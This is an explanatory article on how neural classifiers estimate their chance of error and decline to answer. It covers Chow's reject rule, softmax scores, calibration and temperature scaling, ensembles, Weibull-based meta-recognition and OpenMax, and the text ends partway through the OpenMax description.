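# How neural classifiers estimate when they are likely to be wrong

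## A classifier that can decline to answer

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. For example, it might match a scanned mark to a digit or label a tissue slide "tumour" or "healthy". An ordinary classifier always picks a class, but one with a reject option can also decline to answer, and it has a rule for when to do so. Engineers worked out the theory in the 1950s for machines that read cheques. Researchers now study the same idea, often called selective classification, for medical diagnosis, finance and driving.

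*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes two situations in which a prediction deserves little trust: when the classifier cannot tell the classes apart for inputs of that kind, and when the input is unlike anything in the training set. A system that abstains (gives no answer) in those situations should make fewer errors on the inputs it does answer. It can still save labour, because a person has to review only the inputs it declines. To decide when to abstain, the system must estimate its chance of error on each input, and researchers have long disagreed about how to do this.

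### From a picture to a probability

A neural network receives an image as a grid of pixel brightness values. It passes them through a series of layers, each of which computes weighted sums of the previous layer's numbers and applies a simple non-linear function to them. Training adjusts the weights until the network's answers match the labels on a large set of example images. The layers before the last reduce the image to a feature vector, a list of numbers that makes the classes easier to separate. The final layer uses this vector to compute one score per class. These scores, called logits, can take any value, positive or negative.

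A function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities. It takes the exponential of each logit and divides by the total:

probability of class k = exp(logit of class k) ÷ sum of exp(logit) over all classes

Suppose a network that sorts photographs into apes and bears computes a logit of 3 for "ape" and 1 for "bear". The exponentials are about 20.1 and 2.7, so the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12, and the network outputs "ape". The larger probability, 0.88, is the top softmax score.

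Softmax keeps only the differences between logits. If a network classifies photographs as "ape" or "bear", logits of 4 and 2 give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and so do logits of −4 and −6. This discards information, because low scores for both classes might have been a sign that the photograph shows neither animal. The probabilities must also sum to 1 over the known classes, so with two classes the higher probability is always at least 0.5. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) attributes part of deep networks' trouble with unknown classes to this "closed nature" of softmax. Given a picture of a house number, the network will output "ape" or "bear" unless its designers add another possible output.

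### Scores, thresholds and what they buy

A classifier that can decline to answer usually uses a confidence score and a threshold. A confidence score is any number attached to a prediction that is meant to be high when the prediction is right and low when it is wrong. The top softmax score is a popular choice. The system answers if the score reaches the threshold and abstains if it does not.

Take ten predictions with confidence scores of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81, 0.64 and 0.55. Eight of the predictions are right. The two wrong ones have scores of 0.93 and 0.55. What the system achieves depends on where its operator puts the threshold:

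| Threshold | Answers given | Wrong answers | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10 | 2 | 100% | 20% |
| 0.80 | 8 | 1 | 80% | 12.5% |
| 0.90 | 6 | 1 | 60% | 16.7% |
| 0.95 | 4 | 0 | 40% | 0% |

Coverage is the share of inputs on which the system answers. Selective risk is the error rate among those answers. With a threshold of 0.80, the system accepts the eight most confident of ten predictions, one of which is wrong, so coverage is 80% and selective risk is one in eight. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, call a wrong prediction that the system accepts without a warning a silent failure. A stricter threshold can increase selective risk. Raising it from 0.80 to 0.90 discards two correct answers but keeps the error, so selective risk rises to one in six.

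A single threshold gives little information about the score itself, so researchers also measure how well the score ranks predictions. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Here there are eight correct predictions and two wrong ones, which makes sixteen pairs. All eight correct predictions outrank the error at 0.55, but only four outrank the error at 0.93. The AUROC is therefore 12/16, or 0.75. Random ranking would give 0.5 on average, and perfect ranking would give 1. Other summaries, AURC and AUGRC, add up silent failures over all thresholds.

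*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares real systems with an ideal that ranks every correct prediction above every wrong one. With this ideal ranking, a classifier with 80% accuracy would make no errors until coverage passed 80%. The ten predictions above fall short of the ideal because one mistake is ranked too high.

### Chow's rule

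The best threshold depends on how much harm errors and abstentions do. C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, worked out how to set it in 1957 for machines that read numerals printed on cheques in magnetic ink. A read head turned each character into an electrical signal, and worn printing or noise in the device could make one character's signal resemble another's. In Chow's paper (reprinted with its 1970 sequel in Ashok Agrawala's 1977 anthology *Machine Recognition of Patterns*), the machine could either identify a character or reject it. Chow assigned a loss to every outcome, and the loss could differ between errors, since reading a four as an asterisk might do less harm than reading it as a nine.

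The simplest version has three costs. A correct answer costs 0, an error costs 1 and abstaining costs d. Consider one input, and let p be the largest of its true class probabilities. "True" here means the actual frequency: among all inputs that look exactly like this one, a fraction p belong to the most likely class. Naming that class costs 1 − p on average, and naming any other class costs at least as much. Abstaining costs d. So the system should abstain when 1 − p is greater than d, which is the same as saying:

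abstain when p < 1 − d

Because the rule picks the cheaper option on each input separately, no other rule can have a lower average cost.

With d = 0.1, ten abstentions carry the same penalty as one error, and the threshold is 0.9. If a photograph has a 0.97 chance of showing an ape, answering "ape" has an average penalty of 0.03, which is less than the 0.10 for abstaining, so the system should answer. If the chance is only 0.70, the average penalty for answering rises to 0.30, so the system should abstain. Over a hundred photographs of the second kind, always answering would produce about thirty errors, while abstaining on all of them would carry the same penalty as ten errors.

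Every input the system accepts has a chance of error of at most d, so selective risk cannot exceed d. An input at the threshold has exactly a one-in-ten chance of error, so rejecting such inputs loses nine right answers for each error it removes. With two classes, abstaining is never worthwhile if d is above 0.5, because the more likely class is right at least half the time.

The value of abstaining depends on how much the classes overlap. Chow's 1970 paper includes an example with two equally common classes whose measurements follow bell curves of equal width. If the centres of the curves are two standard deviations apart, a system that always answers is wrong on 15.9% of inputs. With d = 0.1, Chow's formulas imply that the best system abstains on 52% of inputs and gives a wrong answer on 1.8%. With the centres four standard deviations apart and the same d, the system abstains on 6.8% of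 inputs, and errors fall from 2.3% to 0.5%.

The mathematics above is settled when the true probabilities are known, but they almost never are. A softmax output is an estimate learned in training, and its formula does not guarantee that it matches the actual frequencies. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) notes that Chow's rule solves the problem once the class probabilities are available, but that estimating them is difficult, especially with deep networks.

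The estimate need not be exact. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) observes that, if abstaining costs 0.2, the system only has to determine whether the probability is above 0.8; estimates of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. An estimate does harm when it falls on the wrong side of the threshold, as the ten predictions show. If their scores were true probabilities and d were 0.1, the right threshold would be 0.90, but on these cases that threshold costs 1.4 (one error and four abstentions), while a threshold of 0.95 costs 0.6. Ten cases are far too few to set a threshold by, but the mechanism is the same in larger samples.

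An engineer can repair part of the damage. If the scores are in the right order but on the wrong scale, the engineer can use a set of labelled examples to choose a different threshold. The scale may also be wrong by different amounts for different classes. For example, the network may overstate its confidence on bears but not on apes. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* (2000) showed that Chow's single threshold no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. If the order within a class is wrong, however, no threshold for that class will correct it. The system then needs a better score, and most of the research on the subject aims to find one.

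### Three ways to be wrong

A confidence score has to handle failures with different causes. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three and illustrates them with a hypothetical classifier trained to tell apes from bears.

Some errors occur on familiar but ambiguous inputs. The photograph shows an ape of a kind that was in the training set, but leaves hide most of the animal, and the visible part would fit a bear nearly as well. More training data may not help. Hendrickx and colleagues explain that it cannot supply the evidence missing from the input, and that a model too simple for the true boundary between the classes will keep making mistakes near it. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) adds wrong labels in the training data as another source of this kind of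 uncertainty. Chow's rule fits these cases well because the true probabilities are close together, and a good estimate of them would show it.

Other errors occur on familiar classes under changed conditions. The ape may be of a kind absent from the training set, or the image may be blurred. Medical images may come from a different hospital's scanner, and satellite images from a different season. Distribution shift is the general term for such differences between the inputs in training and those in use. A correct answer still exists in these cases, and the classifier may well find it. A system that abstained whenever conditions changed would therefore discard many right answers along with the wrong ones.

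A network may also receive images from classes it was not trained on. For a network that classifies apes and bears, Jaeger and colleagues use the examples of a meerkat, which is another animal, and a house number, which is a different kind of image altogether. Any class the network chooses is wrong, because the true probabilities of "ape" and "bear" are both zero. Softmax still divides a total probability of 1 between them, and the larger share can be close to 1.

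Hendrickx and colleagues and Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues use a coarser division, into ambiguity and novelty, and the latter group counts distribution shift as novelty. The finer division is more useful for judging a warning, because a blurred ape and a meerkat are both novel but only the meerkat is certain to produce an error. The finer division also helps explain why the research is so divided. Jaeger and colleagues found that separate fields had developed with the same stated goal of catching a classifier's failures. Researchers in most of these fields tested their methods only on inputs like those in training, while those working on unfamiliar inputs tested only on unseen classes.

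### What happens after a warning

Abstaining is useful only if the system has a sensible fallback. The easiest is to take another look: Chow's 1970 paper mentions rescanning the character, and a robot can wait for the next camera frame or move to a better angle. A system can also pass the input to another algorithm, perhaps one that is slower but more accurate or that uses a different sensor. If the system controls a machine, it can take a safe action that does not depend on what the object is, such as slowing down or stopping. It can also ask a person, which Chow called manual inspection. Deferring means abstaining and passing the case to a designated fallback, usually a person.

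The choice of fallback determines d. A second scan may take a fraction of a second, while a radiologist's opinion takes longer and costs money, so the same classifier should abstain far more readily when the fallback is a second scan. The value of d should also account for the fallback's own mistakes, including how likely a person is to be wrong when the classifier defers to them. The right fallback depends on the cause of the failure. Another frame may fix motion blur, but it won't help if the image shows a meerkat and the classifier's labels include only apes and bears.

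### Where the warning should come from

Hendrickx and colleagues group the designs by how the part that abstains connects to the part that predicts. The abstaining part can be a filter that doesn't use the classifier's output, a check based on that output, or a component of the same model, trained together with the rest. Within these designs, researchers have proposed quite different signals for deciding when to abstain.

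The simplest method is to abstain when the classifier's top softmax score, or some other function of its logits, is low. Supporters of meta-recognition prefer a second system that predicts whether a recognition system's result is right from the pattern of its scores on the input. In robotics, work on introspection often trains a second model on a perception system's past failures so that it can predict new ones. Other researchers test whether the input resembles the training data, on the grounds that a classifier's output means little when it does not. Others include the option to abstain in training, so that the network learns to predict and to abstain at the same time. With language models, one can also ask the model how sure it is and use the figure it gives as the confidence score.

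## Relying on the classifier's own confidence score

Putting a threshold on the top softmax score takes almost no extra computation, because the classifier already computes the score. Bahat and Shakhnarovich (2020), in *Classification Confidence Estimation with Test-Time Data-Augmentation*, trace the idea to a 1995 paper by Cordella and colleagues. The method needs no second model or collection of past failures. An engineer can add it to a finished classifier without access to the inner layers, and needs labelled examples only to choose the threshold.

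The score also has theoretical support. Chow's rule uses the true probability of the most likely class, and ordinary training pushes the softmax output towards it. Training minimises the negative log-likelihood, which is the average of −log(probability assigned to the right class). If 70% of the photographs that look exactly like a given one show apes, and the network outputs a probability q for "ape", its average loss on them is −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q), which is smallest when q is 0.7. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) cites the general result that the expected loss is at its minimum only when the outputs equal the true class probabilities. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, a threshold on the top softmax score would therefore be Chow's rule. Real networks learn from limited data, so how close they come has to be measured by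 experiment.

### How well the score finds errors

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) made the top softmax score a standard baseline with *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. They trained ordinary classifiers on image and text tasks and checked whether correct predictions on test examples had higher scores than wrong ones.

| Task | Error rate | AUROC | Mean score on wrong answers |
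|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.7% | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| Small photographs, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 5.0% | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Small photographs, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 20.7% | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 11.9% | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| News stories, 40 topics | 7.6% | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| Parts of speech in newspaper text | 3.7% | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Parts of speech in tweets | 12.6% | 0.89 | 0.69 |

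An AUROC of 0.93 can sound better than it is when errors are rare. On CIFAR-10, only one prediction in twenty was wrong, so even a good ranking puts many correct predictions among the low scores. Hendrycks and Gimpel also measured precision, the share of flagged predictions that were errors. Averaged over recall, the share of errors caught, precision was 43%, compared with 5% for random flagging. The score helped a great deal, but on average more than half of the flagged predictions were correct.

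They then mixed the test examples with inputs from other sources and checked whether the familiar inputs had higher scores. Here the AUROC is the chance that a familiar input scores higher than an unfamiliar one. Against photographs of scenes, it was 0.95 for the CIFAR-10 classifier and 0.91 for the CIFAR-100 classifier. For a digit classifier given printed letters, it was 0.85. When the researchers left five topics out of a newsgroup classifier's training, the AUROC for separating those topics from the rest was only 0.75. For the newspaper-trained part-of-speech tagger, it was 0.80 on tweets and 0.61 on blogs, whose style is closer to newspaper text.

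For speech, the researchers used a recogniser that outputs a sequence of sounds. At most moments it outputs a "blank" symbol with high confidence, which hides the difference between normal and abnormal audio, so they left the blank out when they computed the softmax. The resulting scores separated normal audio from audio with added background noise, from places such as airports and streets, with AUROCs of 0.98 to 1.00. For Chinese speech, the AUROC was 0.85.

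These networks are small by current standards, but researchers have continued to use the baseline. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) called it "nontrivial to surpass". Rabanser and Papernot used it as their baseline in 2025, citing a large comparison by Jaeger and colleagues in which it was often hard to beat.

### Overconfident scores in the right order

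The digit classifier's wrong answers had an average score of 0.86, which is far too high if the score is read as the probability of being right. Yet the same scores separated right answers from wrong ones well, with an AUROC of 0.97. AUROC depends only on how often correct predictions score higher than wrong ones. If every correct prediction scored 0.99 and every wrong one 0.95, the scores would be badly overconfident about the wrong ones, but a threshold of 0.97 would separate the two groups perfectly.

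A classifier is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, so about eighty of a hundred predictions with a score of 0.8 should be correct. Calibration does not guarantee that the scores rank predictions usefully. A classifier that is right 80% of the time and gives every prediction a score of 0.8 is perfectly calibrated, but an operator cannot use its scores to decide which predictions to reject.

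The usual measure is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort predictions into bins by score, compare the average score in each bin with the share of predictions that were right, and average the differences:

calibration error = sum over bins of (share of predictions in the bin × |accuracy − average score|)

Guo and colleagues found that more accurate networks could be worse calibrated. On CIFAR-100, a five-layer network with a 1998 design had a calibration error of 4.9%, compared with 16.5% for a far more accurate 110-layer network. They explain that once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can reduce the training loss further by raising its confidence in those answers. In one training run, the loss on test images rose during the later stages even as the error rate fell from 29% to 27%, so the probabilities got worse while the class predictions improved.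 Calibration also got worse as networks became deeper or wider and as penalties on large weights became weaker, although the researchers did not claim that these changes caused the decline.

Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides every logit by the same positive number T before the softmax:

probability of class k = exp(logit of class k ÷ T) ÷ sum of exp(logit ÷ T) over all classes

Dividing the logits by a temperature T above 1 brings the probabilities closer together, and a T below 1 pushes them apart. With logits of 3 for "ape" and 1 for "bear", the top score is 0.88 at T = 1 and 0.73 at T = 2. An engineer chooses the T that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood on labelled examples kept out of training. The network's weights stay the same, and so does its answer, because dividing every logit by the same positive number does not change which one is largest.

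Temperature scaling reduced the 110-layer network's calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3%. For a 152-layer network on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the error fell from 5.5% to 1.9%. More flexible corrections could do worse. One learned a full matrix of weights for the logits, overfitted its labelled examples and raised the 110-layer network's error to 25.5%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) still describes temperature scaling as the simplest and most effective correction after training.

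The method lets an operator use Chow's threshold of 1 − d without adjustment, but it assumes that later inputs come from the same distribution as the examples used to choose T.

### What rescaling can and cannot change

Many calibration methods take the finished confidence score and map it to a new number. If the map is strictly increasing, it does not change how the inputs rank, so at any given coverage (for example, the 80% of inputs with the highest scores) the system accepts the same predictions and makes the same errors as before. A map that gives a range of scores the same value can make the ranking worse, because it creates ties that the system has to break arbitrarily.

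Temperature scaling works differently, because it acts on the logits before the softmax combines them. Consider two inputs to a classifier with four classes:

| Input | Logits | Top score at T = 1 | Top score at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 1, −10, −10 | 0.731 | 0.881 |
| B | 2, 0, 0, 0 | 0.711 | 0.948 |

At a temperature of 1 the system would accept A before B, and at 0.5 it would accept B before A. To see why, divide the top and bottom of the softmax formula by the largest term:

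top score = 1 ÷ (1 + sum of exp(−gap ÷ T) over the other classes)

A class's gap is how far its logit lies below the largest one. Input A has one close rival, with a gap of 1, and two classes too far behind to matter. Input B has three rivals with gaps of 2. Lowering the temperature T shrinks the exp(−gap/T) terms with large gaps fastest, which raises B's confidence score relative to A's. The two scores are equal when exp(−1/T) = 3 exp(−2/T), at a temperature of about 0.91. B scores higher below that temperature, and A scores higher above it. With only two classes, each input has a single gap, so changing the temperature cannot change the order of the scores.

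Overconfident networks usually need a temperature above 1, and raising the temperature can also reorder inputs. In an example from Rabanser and Papernot, two inputs have top scores of 0.576 and 0.512 at a temperature of 1, but 0.411 and 0.428 at a temperature of 3. They argue that such swaps are very rare because two inputs tie only at isolated temperatures. Their measurements are more persuasive than this argument, since a pair that ties at one temperature can stay in the new order at every higher temperature.

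Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, a doctoral thesis that includes these experiments, reports results for three networks on CIFAR-100. The ranking gap below is the shortfall in accuracy compared with an ideal ranking, averaged over all levels of coverage:

| Network and measure | Top softmax score | With temperature scaling | Ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network: ranking gap | 0.086 | 0.085 | 0.065 |
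| Small network: calibration error | 0.142 | 0.008 | 0.019 |
| ResNet-18: ranking gap | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.026 |
| ResNet-18: calibration error | 0.052 | 0.045 | 0.026 |
| WideResNet-50: ranking gap | 0.031 | 0.032 | 0.026 |
| WideResNet-50: calibration error | 0.066 | 0.050 | 0.030 |

Temperature scaling nearly eliminated the small network's calibration error but barely changed its ranking. Rabanser and Papernot cite other studies in which it improved the ranking slightly. An engineer who wants to catch more errors at the same coverage therefore needs new information about each input, which averaging several predictions can provide.

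### Averaging several predictions

Dropout sampling gets several predictions from one network. Dropout is a training technique that sets randomly chosen internal values of the network to zero at each step, so that the network does not rely too heavily on any one of them. Engineers normally switch it off after training. For dropout sampling, they leave it on and run the same input through the network many times, zeroing different values each time. They can then average each class's probability across the runs and use the largest average as the confidence score, or measure how much the predicted class's probability varies between runs.

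*Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) gave the method its theoretical basis by showing that training with dropout can be treated as approximate Bayesian inference. A Bayesian model averages the predictions from many settings of its weights, counting each setting in proportion to how well it fits the training data and prior assumptions. Doing this exactly usually takes too much computation for a large network. A network already trained with dropout needs no retraining, but thirty runs take about thirty times the computation of one.

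Dropout sampling has worked less well in practice than in theory. Bahat and Shakhnarovich report that in a 2017 comparison, the variation between dropout runs was about as good as the top softmax score on the CIFAR datasets but significantly worse on ImageNet. In Rabanser's tests on small pictures of clothing, the ranking gap was 0.020 with dropout sampling and 0.019 with the plain score.

An ensemble uses several separately trained networks instead. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) proposed this as a simpler alternative to Bayesian methods. An engineer trains, say, five networks of the same design from different random starting weights, runs each input through all five, averages their probabilities for each class, and uses the largest average as the confidence score.

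Suppose the first network in an ensemble of five gives "ape" a probability of 0.95 on each of two photographs. On one photograph the other four give 0.93, 0.96, 0.94 and 0.92, so the average is 0.94. On the other they give 0.30, 0.90, 0.25 and 0.85, so the average is 0.65. The ensemble's average therefore distinguishes two photographs that the first network scored identically. The ensemble requires five times as much training as a single network and five times as much computation for each input.

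In the CIFAR-100 experiments, ensembles reduced the ranking gap by between 16% and 24%, the largest improvement of any method tested. Moving from the small network to a single ResNet-18 reduced it by more than 60%, so a team that can use a better network may gain more from that than from an ensemble of five weak ones. Ensembles can lose their advantage when training must protect the privacy of people in the data, because each network gets only a share of the total privacy allowance and so needs more noise in its training. On the clothing pictures, the ensemble's gap was 0.010 in ordinary training, about half that of a single network. Under a privacy limit, the ensemble's gap was 0.027 and the single network's was 0.023.

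Other methods get varied predictions with less computation. Rabanser used a single training run, saving intermediate versions of the network and scoring each input by how far their predictions disagreed with the final version's. In ordinary training on the clothing pictures, this gave a gap of 0.007. Bahat and Shakhnarovich also used a single network, but averaged its softmax output over shifted, flipped or otherwise altered copies of the image. On photographs of house numbers, with selective risk held at 1%, this raised coverage from 17% to 56%. On ImageNet, the gain was only 1.7 percentage points with their most accurate network. The alterations have to suit the images. Using mirror images of digits made the confidence score much worse, because a mirrored digit is no longer a natural digit.

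There is less evidence on large pretrained classifiers. Rabanser and Papernot suggest starting from a pretrained network because its richer features can improve both accuracy and confidence scores, but they also cite work in which pretraining made selective classification worse. Their tests on large language models were preliminary.

### What the last layer leaves out

The main objection to all these methods is that they use only the network's output. A ResNet-18 represents an image with 512 numbers just before its final layer, and the top softmax score reduces them to one. Inputs A and B above have almost the same score at a temperature of 1, although one has a single close rival class and the other has three distant ones. This reduction may also discard information about whether the input resembles the training data, and a network can be highly confident about inputs far from any it was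 trained on.

Hendrycks and Gimpel found early evidence for this objection themselves. They extended a classifier with a decoder, which reconstructs the input from the network's internal representation, and a small scoring network, which they trained to tell clean examples from artificially distorted ones. On a speech task, the average AUROC for detecting unfamiliar audio rose from 0.80 with the softmax score to 0.97 with the added parts, even though training included none of the kinds of noise used in the test. For the digit classifier, the average rose from 0.93 to 1.00.

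The softmax score gave a weaker warning about unfamiliar audio, but its defenders can reply that the classifier is not necessarily wrong on such audio. In the speech experiment, the classifier's error rate was 29.7% on the normal test audio and 30.4% on the unfamiliar audio. A system that abstained on everything unfamiliar would have withheld answers that were correct nearly 70% of the time and wrong only slightly more often than usual.

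Using information from inside the network has also improved error detection only slightly in some tests. Bahat and Shakhnarovich compared methods on a ten-class photograph dataset, scoring each from 0 for the worst possible ranking to 100 for an ideal one. The top softmax score reached 77.9, and a method based on distances between internal activations reached 78.2. Averaging the softmax output over altered copies of the image reached 81.3 without using internal activations. The comparison tested only one internal method on one fairly weak classifier, so it does not show that the inner layers provide no additional useful information.

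The reply also fails when the input belongs to a class the network has never seen, because every answer is then wrong. When the digit classifier received printed letters, the added parts raised the AUROC from 0.87 to 1.00. For familiar classes, Rabanser and Papernot describe a direct test, which trains a second model to predict the classifier's errors from its feature vectors. If the second model predicts errors better than the classifier's own score does, the score is missing usable information.

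## Meta-recognition from the pattern of match scores

Meta-recognition uses a second system to examine all of a recogniser's scores instead of only the largest. The idea comes from biometrics, which identifies people by their faces, fingerprints or other physical traits. A face recogniser compares a new photograph with a stored photograph of each person in a gallery and computes a match score, which should be high when both show the same person. It then names the person with the highest score. With 500 people in the gallery, a search produces 500 scores, at most one of which is for the right person.

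### Image quality as a predictor

Engineers first tried to predict failures from the photograph itself. If it was dark or out of focus, the system could request another. Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues accept in *Meta-Recognition* (2010) that very poor quality generally predicts recognition failure very well. But they also cite face recognition research in which out-of-focus photographs got better match scores and different quality measures gave conflicting indications of performance. Phillips and Beveridge, whom they also cite, had argued that a perfect quality measure would be equivalent to a perfect matcher.

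*Predicting Biometric Facial Recognition Failure with Similarity Surfaces and Support Vector Machines* (Scheirer, Bendale and Boult, 2008) tested three image quality measures, and a combination of them, on 12,000 outdoor photographs taken in varied weather. None was useful for predicting recognition failures. Two predictors that used match scores did significantly better on the same photographs.

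Li, Gao and Boult introduced this kind of predictor in 2005. They used AdaBoost, which combines many weak rules into one classifier, to learn which patterns of match scores went with failures. Scheirer, Bendale and Boult used a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that separates two sets of examples by the widest margin. Their most successful input was the nine differences between the top score and each of the next nine. The gap between the top two scores gave usable results in only two of their experiments, so the lower scores evidently carried information too.

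They also tried a version that needs no gallery. Face recognisers line up photographs by eye position, so the researchers moved the assumed eye positions by a few pixels, 225 times per photograph, and studied how the match score changed. With two of the recognisers, the predictor missed about 10% of failures and raised false alarms on about 5% of successes, but the test sets had only 200 and 400 cases.

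Predictors like these have to learn from recorded successes and failures. They also lacked a theory of why the scores should indicate an error, and the 2010 paper was meant to provide one.

### Testing whether the top score is an outlier

Scheirer and colleagues define a meta-recognition system as one that receives information about a recogniser's state, analyses how well the recogniser is performing, and sends control information back to it. Besides raising a warning, the system could therefore call in an operator, combine the recogniser's result with another algorithm's, or have the recogniser take another photograph.

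The test starts by assuming that recognition has failed. Under this null hypothesis, the top score is the largest of many non-match scores. If the top score is implausibly high for a non-match, the system rejects the hypothesis and predicts that recognition succeeded.

The test needs a model of the non-match scores but not of the match scores. A single search produces at most one match score, which is not enough to estimate a distribution. Pooling match scores from many searches would assume that they all follow the same distribution, which the researchers consider dubious. Non-match scores are plentiful and all come from the photograph in question. But only the highest of them matter, and a curve fitted to all 499 would mostly describe those in the middle.

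Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest and smallest values in a sample. Its central theorem resembles the better-known one about averages and the bell curve. Take the largest of n independent draws from the same distribution, shift and rescale it suitably, and let n grow. If the result settles into a stable shape, that shape belongs to one of three families, regardless of the distribution behind the draws. One formula covers all three:

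chance that the maximum is at most z = exp(−(1 + ξ(z − μ) ÷ σ)^(−1/ξ))

Here μ sets the location, σ the spread and ξ the shape. A positive ξ gives the Fréchet family, which has a long upper tail, and a negative ξ gives the reversed Weibull family, which has an upper limit. As ξ approaches zero, the formula becomes the Gumbel distribution.

The highest scores in one search are not automatically maxima in this sense. Scheirer and colleagues therefore treat the gallery as divided into groups, which they call portfolios. The highest scores overall are likely to be the best scores in their groups. Because most recognisers produce scores with a fixed minimum and maximum, the researchers conclude that the Weibull family is the right one. A limit on the scores does not guarantee this, because the maxima follow a Gumbel distribution if the scores thin out fast enough near their upper limit.

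### The test on invented scores

Suppose a recogniser with scores from 0 to 1,000 searches its gallery for the people in two photographs:

| Photograph | Top score | Next five scores |
|---|---|---|
| A | 560 | 500, 480, 470, 460, 440 |
| B | 620 | 600, 576, 564, 552, 528 |

The algorithm keeps the n highest scores (here n is 6) and sets the top one aside, because a real match would distort the fit. It then fits a Weibull distribution to the rest:

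chance that a non-match scores above x = exp(−(x ÷ scale)^shape)

For photograph A, the best fit has a scale of about 480 and a shape of about 25.9. The chance of a non-match scoring above 560 is then about 10⁻²⁴. Photograph B's five lower scores are each 1.2 times A's, so its fit has the same shape and a scale of about 576. The chance of a non-match scoring above 620 is then about one in a thousand.

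Scheirer and colleagues often got good results by requiring a chance below one in a hundred million. By that standard, the system accepts the result for A and flags the result for B, even though B has the higher top score. A plain threshold of 600 would accept B and flag A. In B's case, the photograph resembles everyone in the gallery fairly well, so a score of 620 is weak evidence of a correct match.

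Five scores are far too few for a real fit, and 10⁻²⁴ is not a literal probability. The strict standard makes sense partly because the top score is by definition higher than the scores in the fit, so even a non-match in first place will look somewhat unusual.

### How well it predicted failures

Scheirer and colleagues tested the method on faces, fingerprints, objects and image retrieval:

| Recogniser | Right results | Wrong results | Tail size |
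|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, algorithm C | 462 | 55 | 75 of 517 scores |
| Faces, algorithm G | 436 | 81 | 75 of 517 |
| Fingerprints, one index finger | 448 | 69 | 75 of 517 |
| Fingerprints, the other index finger | 481 | 36 | 75 of 517 |
| Faces, FERET photographs | 935 | 269 | 200 of about 1,200 |
| Objects under changing light | 227 | 273 | 25 to 200 of 500 |
| Image retrieval, four methods | 1,116 to 1,360 | 264 to 508 | 25 of 50 |

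The evaluation used two error rates: the share of wrong results that the test accepts, and the share of right results that it flags. Making the test stricter lowers the first and raises the second. The equal error rate is the value at which the two rates are equal.

The recogniser alone was wrong on 22.3% of the 1,204 FERET searches. The equal error rate was roughly 10% for the Weibull test and 20% for a plain threshold on the top score. At those settings, the Weibull test would accept about 868 results, 27 of them wrong (a selective risk of 3.1%), while the plain threshold would accept about 802, 54 of them wrong (6.7%). A simpler correction, which rescales each search's scores by the average and spread of its non-match scores, did better than the plain threshold but worse than the Weibull test.

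This comparison used raw match scores, each of which depends on only one person in the gallery. The top softmax score also depends on how far below it the other classes score, so it contains some of the information that the Weibull test adds. The test's advantage over raw scores is therefore weak evidence that it would beat a softmax threshold.

The method has one main setting, the tail size n, which is the number of scores used in the fit. The fit is unstable if n is too small, and it describes ordinary scores instead of extreme ones if n is too large. The theory does not give a value for n, and Scheirer and colleagues found that the choice strongly affected accuracy and that the best n increased with the size of the gallery. In the image retrieval tests they used half of all the scores, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a tail contains only extreme scores.

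### Independence and the number of classes

The theorem also assumes that the scores are independent, but match scores are not. Relatives in a gallery, for example, tend to score alike. Scheirer and colleagues replace independence with a weaker condition called exchangeability, which holds if reordering the scores would not change their joint distribution. With some further mild conditions, the same families of distributions still apply.

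That answers the mathematical objection, but a practical one remains. Scheirer, Bendale and Boult had noted that galleries often contain clusters, such as several photographs of one person taken over time. If the gallery in the example held a second photograph of the person in A, with a score of 550, the algorithm would leave out the 560 but include the 550 in its model of non-matches. The correct match would then look much less unusual.

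The test also needs many classes. A classifier that sorts photographs into apes and bears produces only one score besides the top one, and a ten-class classifier produces nine. Most of the small classifiers in the experiments on softmax scores would have almost no tail to fit.

### OpenMax

*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* adapted the idea to neural networks as OpenMax, a method aimed at unseen classes. OpenMax compares the whole pattern of an input's logits with the usual pattern for a class. Bendale and Boult did not treat the logits as separate match scores because related classes respond together. For example, a photograph of a hammerhead shark also produces high logits for other sharks and for whales, but not for baseballs. They also ruled out fitting the softmax probabilities directly because the softmax rescales them to sum to 1.

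To prepare the method for a network with 1,000 classes, an engineer uses the training images that the network classifies correctly:

1. For each class, average the images' logits to get a class mean of 1,000 numbers.
2. Measure the distance between each image's logits and its class mean.
3. Fit a Weibull distribution to the 20 largest distances in each class.

The system then handles each new image as follows:

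1. Find the ten classes with the highest logits, and measure the image's distance from each of their means.
2. Use each class's Weibull distribution to turn the distance into a probability that the image is an outlier for that class.
3. Reduce the ten logits according to these probabilities.
4. Add up the amounts removed, and use the total as the logit of an extra class, "unknown".
5. Apply softmax to all 1,001 logits, and abstain if "unknown" comes first or the largest probability is below a threshold.

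The reduction in step 3 depends on a class's rank as well as its outlier probability:

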